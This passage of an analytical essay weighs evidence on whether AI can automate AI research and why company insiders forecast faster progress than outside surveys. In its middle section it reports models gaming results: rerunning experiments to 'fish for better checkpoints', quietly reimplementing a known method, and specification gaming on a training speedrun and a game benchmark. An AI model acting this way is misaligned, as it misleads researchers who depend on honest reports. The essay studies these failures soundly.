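The weakest assumption is that the new code is as useful as the old. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people use it to build tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which in Kwa's model roughly doubles researchers' output. His overall best guess is a 2.5-fold gain. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes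 research 1.8 times faster overall, and doubling the speed of research requires a gain of about 3.5 times. These figures come from the second quarter of 2026, so they agree fairly well with METR's estimate for October.

### Giving AI a whole project

Finding the missing learning method would require somebody to think of an idea, test it properly and recognise when it had failed. In October, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) reported an Epoch AI test of whether AI models could do this. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

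The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that the models had not seen, in which an AI teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. SDPO belongs to the same broad family as the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used to reduce forgetting, so the test is unusually relevant to whether AI could find a method for continual learning.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

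Both models hid how badly they had done. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Human researchers who have to check for this lose some of the time AI was supposed to save.

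Newer models did better, but they probably knew about SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the original paper, the model could not match the published score. So implementing the idea was difficult, as well as having it.

One method is a small sample, and the comparison holds AI to a high standard. Published methods are successes selected from many human attempts, and most researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would not produce an equally good one on demand either.

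*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would any other submission.

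The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It proposed much the same directions as the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

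The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but think the papers were too poor for such bias to have changed the result. The agent had also sent its drafts to other AI systems for criticism, and none recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. These systems noticed many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

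That failure matters for the insiders' argument because the agent received good feedback for days and did not change how it worked. This closely resembles Patel's complaint about AI editors. The results support O'Neill's view that automated research is not a way around the missing ability.

These tests are consistent with METR's findings. METR also says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described "signs of life". A research assistant that fails at whole projects can still double a good team's speed. The models in both tests were older than those Anthropic's staff were using by October. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and a clear success would greatly strengthen Patel's case.

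### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected to Patel's essay, arguing that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including pre-training loss. Others would be how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on very old texts could work out general relativity. He added that machine-learning researchers can improve training data without expertise in other fields.

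Patel's reply works well for pre-training, where the measure is clear and improvements have carried over to many other abilities. It works less well for learning on the job. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the game Earthborne Rangers jumped because it found one powerful card, so even a good test of learning can reward something else. The Epoch AI models looked for lucky results when they couldn't make real progress. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a smaller case, in which models tried to cut the time needed to train an image classifier. Fable 5 was the best at both doing the task and gaming it.

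Wu's objection does not rule out automated research, but it implies that people must keep inventing tests and checking whether high scores mean anything, because AI can't easily take over that work. If that work is 10% of the total and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast.

Ramez Naam found that models could handle much longer tasks on METR-style measures than in the everyday work of OpenAI and Google. METR's speed-up also relies on well-specified tasks, so real research may be improving less than AECI suggests. But Naam's evidence would undermine the speed-up only if this gap were growing, because overstating ability by the same factor every year doesn't affect METR's comparison of rates of progress. The success rate of OpenAI's models on its own researchers' tasks doubled between March and October, which suggests that practical ability is rising quickly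 too.

### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

A one-time doubling of speed is very different from a loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort.
3. More effort produces better models.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first step, full automation of AI research soon, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in useful labour. They made him only modestly more confident about the second step, an explosion afterwards. Anthropic has doubled its speed without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, which counts against the strongest bottleneck theories. But a shortage could still appear later, and some methods may be discoverable only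 with larger training runs.

Small differences in the strength of the loop have large effects over time. Suppose each step of progress equals one year of progress at the old pace, and the first step takes 12 months. If each later step takes 70% as long as the one before, the first ten steps take a little over three years, but if each takes 10% longer because ideas become harder to find, they take about 16 years. One year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

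Patel forecasts a single year in which AI advances as much as it would from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which is about six years of normal progress. Epoch AI estimates that normal progress comes from a factor of five a year from compute and a factor of three from better methods. If compute kept growing at its usual rate during Patel's year, methods would have to improve about 13 times as fast as usual. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take about 110 times as much effective research labour if research compute were no more plentiful than usual. Millions of AI copies might supply this labour, but they would also need chips, and the formula may not hold so far outside what researchers have observed.

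Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance, but his other forecasts don't suggest that he expects progress to stall. According to Patel, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would partly meet one of the measures Patel proposes for general progress, yet Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040. He evidently thinks that much could remain to be automated after AI has mastered such tasks. His caution about the explosion seems better supported than Patel's confidence, because people outside the companies can check so little.

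However, finding the missing learning method does not depend on an explosion. In 2025, Patel expected human-like learning on the job in about 2032. If that was a good estimate at the old pace of research, about five and a half years of work remained in December 2026. That work would take until early 2031 at METR's low figure of 1.3x the old pace, until about September 2029 at 2x, and until late 2028 at 3x. These dates assume that finding a new learning method speeds up as much as the well-specified work METR measured, and the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests give most reason to doubt that assumption.

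## Why are insiders more confident than outsiders?

Insiders are more confident partly because they know more. They use new models months before the public does, and many have watched the same trends hold for years. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, so agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it looks. Outsiders have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, while company leaders have been more accurate but somewhat too optimistic. Neither group has much of a record yet of predicting how soon AI will transform the economy.

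### What outsiders expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

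The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When Grace's team asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so the date for full automation should not be 69 years after the date for such machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

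The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

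A third survey, by the website AI Digest, collected forecasts from 421 volunteers around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers as mostly junior AI professionals who expect AI to advance quickly and think it could end badly.

| Survey | Who answered | What AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
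| The same | The same | Be able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest, about the start of 2025 | 421 volunteers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | Meet the AGI definition above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80% likely, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. Multiplying that 80% by the probability attached to each date gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s.

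Schulman's best guess for AI that beats top experts at all cognitive work on a computer is 2029 or 2030. LEAP's AGI is easier to build, since it has to beat very good professionals rather than the best experts, yet the panel expects it at least about 20 years later. Part of the difference is that LEAP also requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price and most of the panel to agree that it counts. The panel also answered before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September and before METR's November report on Anthropic, so its members may now expect AGI sooner. But in February 2026, only a few months before the survey, Amodei gave about a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" by early 2029.

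The gap is smaller when the question is about AI's impact. The institute asked panellists to place AI in 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least the level of agriculture, which is close to Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters gave about 32%. These figures are averages and the AGI dates are medians, which may explain part of the contrast. Some panellists may also think, as Karnofsky did, that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything.

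One widely quoted LEAP result was a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would develop new cancer cures by itself and outcompete any software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) objected that the panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would call progress rapid in 2030. If everyone expected that share to be 23%, the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought the rapid scenario at all likely. The institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

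Economists usually forecast AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how AI would affect the American economy. Their sample included 69 leading economists, according to a summary on beSpacific (2026). An economist can expect modest growth and still agree with Schulman about what AI will be able to do in 2030, because companies take time to adopt it. Forecasts of growth and of AGI therefore can't be compared directly.

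### Where outsiders were too slow

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

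Both groups of forecasters were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Researchers who publish on AI also underestimated its progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

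The LEAP experts did better in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. AI solved the first problem little more than a year after the survey. Events with a chance of about 6% do sometimes happen, so this miss alone would not discredit the panel.

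But the panel's short-term forecasts were also too low. In spring 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, according to Todd, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

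Outsiders were right about some important things. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. The AI Digest volunteers predicted 2025's benchmark scores quite well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%. Yet even this unusually optimistic group underestimated the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025 rather than the $16 billion they expected.

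### How insiders' predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: talking to a model for an hour will be like talking to a generally well-educated person | 2025 or 2026 | Right |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for programming as a whole |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputable |
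| Musk: AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Douglas: a satisfying solution to continual learning | End of 2026 | Not public by early December |

Amodei's 2023 forecast of how well AI would converse was impressive, since the models of that time were far worse. When Patel brought it up in 2026, he agreed that it had come true but found this unsatisfying, because he had expected an AI that could converse that well to automate much of white-collar work. Conversation was a poor test of whether AI could do a job.

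Amodei has defended the prediction about code by saying that AI did write about 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers. That may be true, but he had not limited the prediction to companies like his own. He also says that critics confused writing 90% of the lines with replacing 90% of the engineers. He is right, but this distinction makes the prediction less important than it sounded, because engineers can still spend their days deciding what the AI should write and checking its code.

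Douglas's prediction is hard to score because "satisfying" has no agreed meaning. If it means learning from a week of playing a board game, a few models have come close to human performance by keeping notes. If it means learning a job over several months, the prediction will be wrong unless a company reveals something in the last weeks of the year.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses include the predictions by Altman and Musk and Amodei's prediction about code. This 20% success rate is not a fair measure of insiders, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. It also counts Altman's prediction simply as a miss, although he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. Todd judges that company leaders were usually only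 a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, Amodei's "one to three years" from February 2026 would become one to nine years, ending in early 2035. But nobody knows whether it applies. An insider whose coding forecast was a few months too early could be decades too early in forecasting economic transformation, if that depends on something that coding doesn't test.

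The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions more systematically than any company has. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind.

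Even a careful grade depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category, but weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. Their original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Real horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

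### What insiders can see

If private information explains the gap, outsiders who gain access to it should move towards the insiders' views. METR's stay at Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of this. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier and Patel became more confident. At least some of what insiders knew was therefore new to well-informed outsiders.

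But much of it was public. Mowshowitz argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their research. He asks what else anyone had expected METR to find. On this account, outsiders had the information but didn't believe the companies, and METR was mainly a more trusted source. This is probably right overall, but it is less fair to people who answered surveys in the spring. The LEAP panel could not watch Claude take on a growing share of Anthropic's research from week to week, as the company's staff could.

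Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, can't rule out that the leading companies have made frightening breakthroughs they haven't published, but he thinks it more likely that insiders are reacting to seeing thousands of AI agents do useful work. He would shorten his own timelines if AI began producing fundamental new ideas.

Inside access alone doesn't make people agree. Erdil works at Google DeepMind but is much less confident than most insiders. He may not have seen evidence as strong as Anthropic's, but other people at leading companies can't see each other's evidence either, and many of them are confident.

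### Years of watching trends hold

Amodei has bet on scaling since about 2017, and the bet has repeatedly succeeded. An outsider who reads about the latest model may see it as a surprise that probably won't be repeated. If this difference matters, extending current trends should produce better forecasts than ordinary judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that did this beat the individual forecasters, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it.

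A formula that assumed no change also did well in the forecasting tournament, because most of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Superforecasters who have learned to expect little change will usually be right about politics, but the same habit makes them underestimate how fast AI will progress.

Todd admits to a related mistake about FrontierMath. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects it to keep rising by two points each period will predict 10% after three more periods, whereas someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. Todd had expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 97% only in 2030, but it was already 94% by September 2026. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but recognising it early would have made Todd's forecast much better.

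Trends are less useful for predicting when higher test scores will lead to transformation. Among the AI Digest volunteers, those who expected AI to do everything better than humans by 2030 predicted 2025 no more accurately than those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about when AI will do most work, because Erdil considers the scores a weaker sign of progress towards that point. An insider's long experience of rising scores can't settle this disagreement, because nobody has yet experienced the transition to AI doing most work.

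### Who joins and who stays

Insiders can be more confident than outsiders even if they learn nothing on the job, because people who already expect transformative AI soon are more likely to join AI companies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 qualified researchers expect it within five years. Half of them join AI companies because they think nothing else matters as much, while only 5% of the other 900 join. The companies then employ 50 believers and 45 doubters, so about 53% of insiders hold a view that only 10% of the field shares.

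The surveys suggest that selection can have a very large effect on forecasts. Grace and colleagues used nearly the same definition of human-level AI as AI Digest. Grace's team contacted published researchers, while AI Digest recruited volunteers mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and AI Digest's gave the same chance by 2030. AI progress in the year or so between the surveys probably accounts for some of the 17-year gap, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

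Individual careers also suggest that AI companies attract people who already expect rapid progress. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of AI up to 2026, and he still expects rapid progress after leaving. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the forecast has held up surprisingly well. So selection can bring in people who are right, but it means that their numbers inside a company aren't evidence that they are right.

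A better test would record people's forecasts before they joined a company, a year later, and after they left, and compare them with the forecasts of similar people who turned down the same jobs. If insiders' views changed little after they joined, selection would explain most of the gap. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Money, status and culture

People at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on AI being important. If money were the main reason for their forecasts, they should become more sceptical after they leave. But Kokotajlo and Christiano have both left OpenAI, and they have some of the most alarming forecasts. The companies' spending is more mixed evidence of whether they believe their forecasts. Anthropic has bought less compute than its fastest forecast would require, but fear of bankruptcy is enough to explain that.

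In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Schulman wrote in a comment on the statement that the companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure. A slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' shares, so the statement is evidence that many of them are sincere, but it is fairly weak evidence because signing required little of them and nobody has to slow down yet. The statement also implies that the signatories' work is extremely important, which is good for their status whether or not they are right.

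Sincere people can still make each other overconfident. Lambert thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern about AI. He recalls that loud warnings in 2023 and 2024 did not come true on schedule, and says that the step from recent incidents to human extinction "feels very religious". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, complains of "bandwagoning" among people concerned about AI safety. He expects them to be "directionally correct" but wrong about the dates, and he expects no superintelligence for at least eight years.

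These are the impressions of two experienced observers, neither of whom has measured the effect. If culture were shaping the forecasts, forecasters would change their dates after dramatic news or a respected colleague's change of mind, even without new information about AI. That is hard to distinguish from learning, because news about AI usually contains new information. Lambert also has a stake in the argument, since he develops open models and thinks the earlier warnings harmed them.

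### How far an outsider should move

Williams gives a good reason to start with a low probability, which is that changes as large and fast as the ones insiders predict have almost never happened. What an insider's opinion should add depends on how often such insiders would say the same thing if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance they say it if true) / (chance they say it if false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An insider then says that it is likely. If 90% of such insiders would say so if transformative AI were coming by then, and 20% would say so if it weren't, the outsider's new odds are 0.25 × 0.9/0.2 = 1.125, which is a probability of 53%. The table adds two less reliable kinds of insider and an outsider who starts at 2%.

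| Insiders who would say it if it were false | Starting from 20% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 8% |
| 53% | 30% | 3% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% |

The middle row uses the imaginary companies above, where selection alone would lead 53% of the staff to say it. The outsider should then raise their probability from 20% to 30%. Ten such insiders would raise it to 98% if their opinions were independent, but they see the same data and talk to each other, so the probability should be much closer to 30%.

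By the same arithmetic, an insider's disagreement should count for more than agreement. If 90% of insiders would say that transformative AI is likely when it is, and 53% would say so when it isn't, an insider who declines to say so should lower an outsider's probability from 20% to about 5%. Erdil's disagreement should move an outsider much less than that, because he argued publicly for long timelines before he joined Google DeepMind and would probably still do so if he were wrong.

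A change of mind is more informative than a long-held view, because the person's earlier opinion doesn't explain it. Patel spent much of 2025 arguing that human-like learning was years away, so his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 deserves more weight than the same forecast from someone who has always held it. But Patel and the AI Futures Project both changed their forecasts after the same METR report, so an outsider who has already taken that report into account should not count these changes as two more pieces of evidence.
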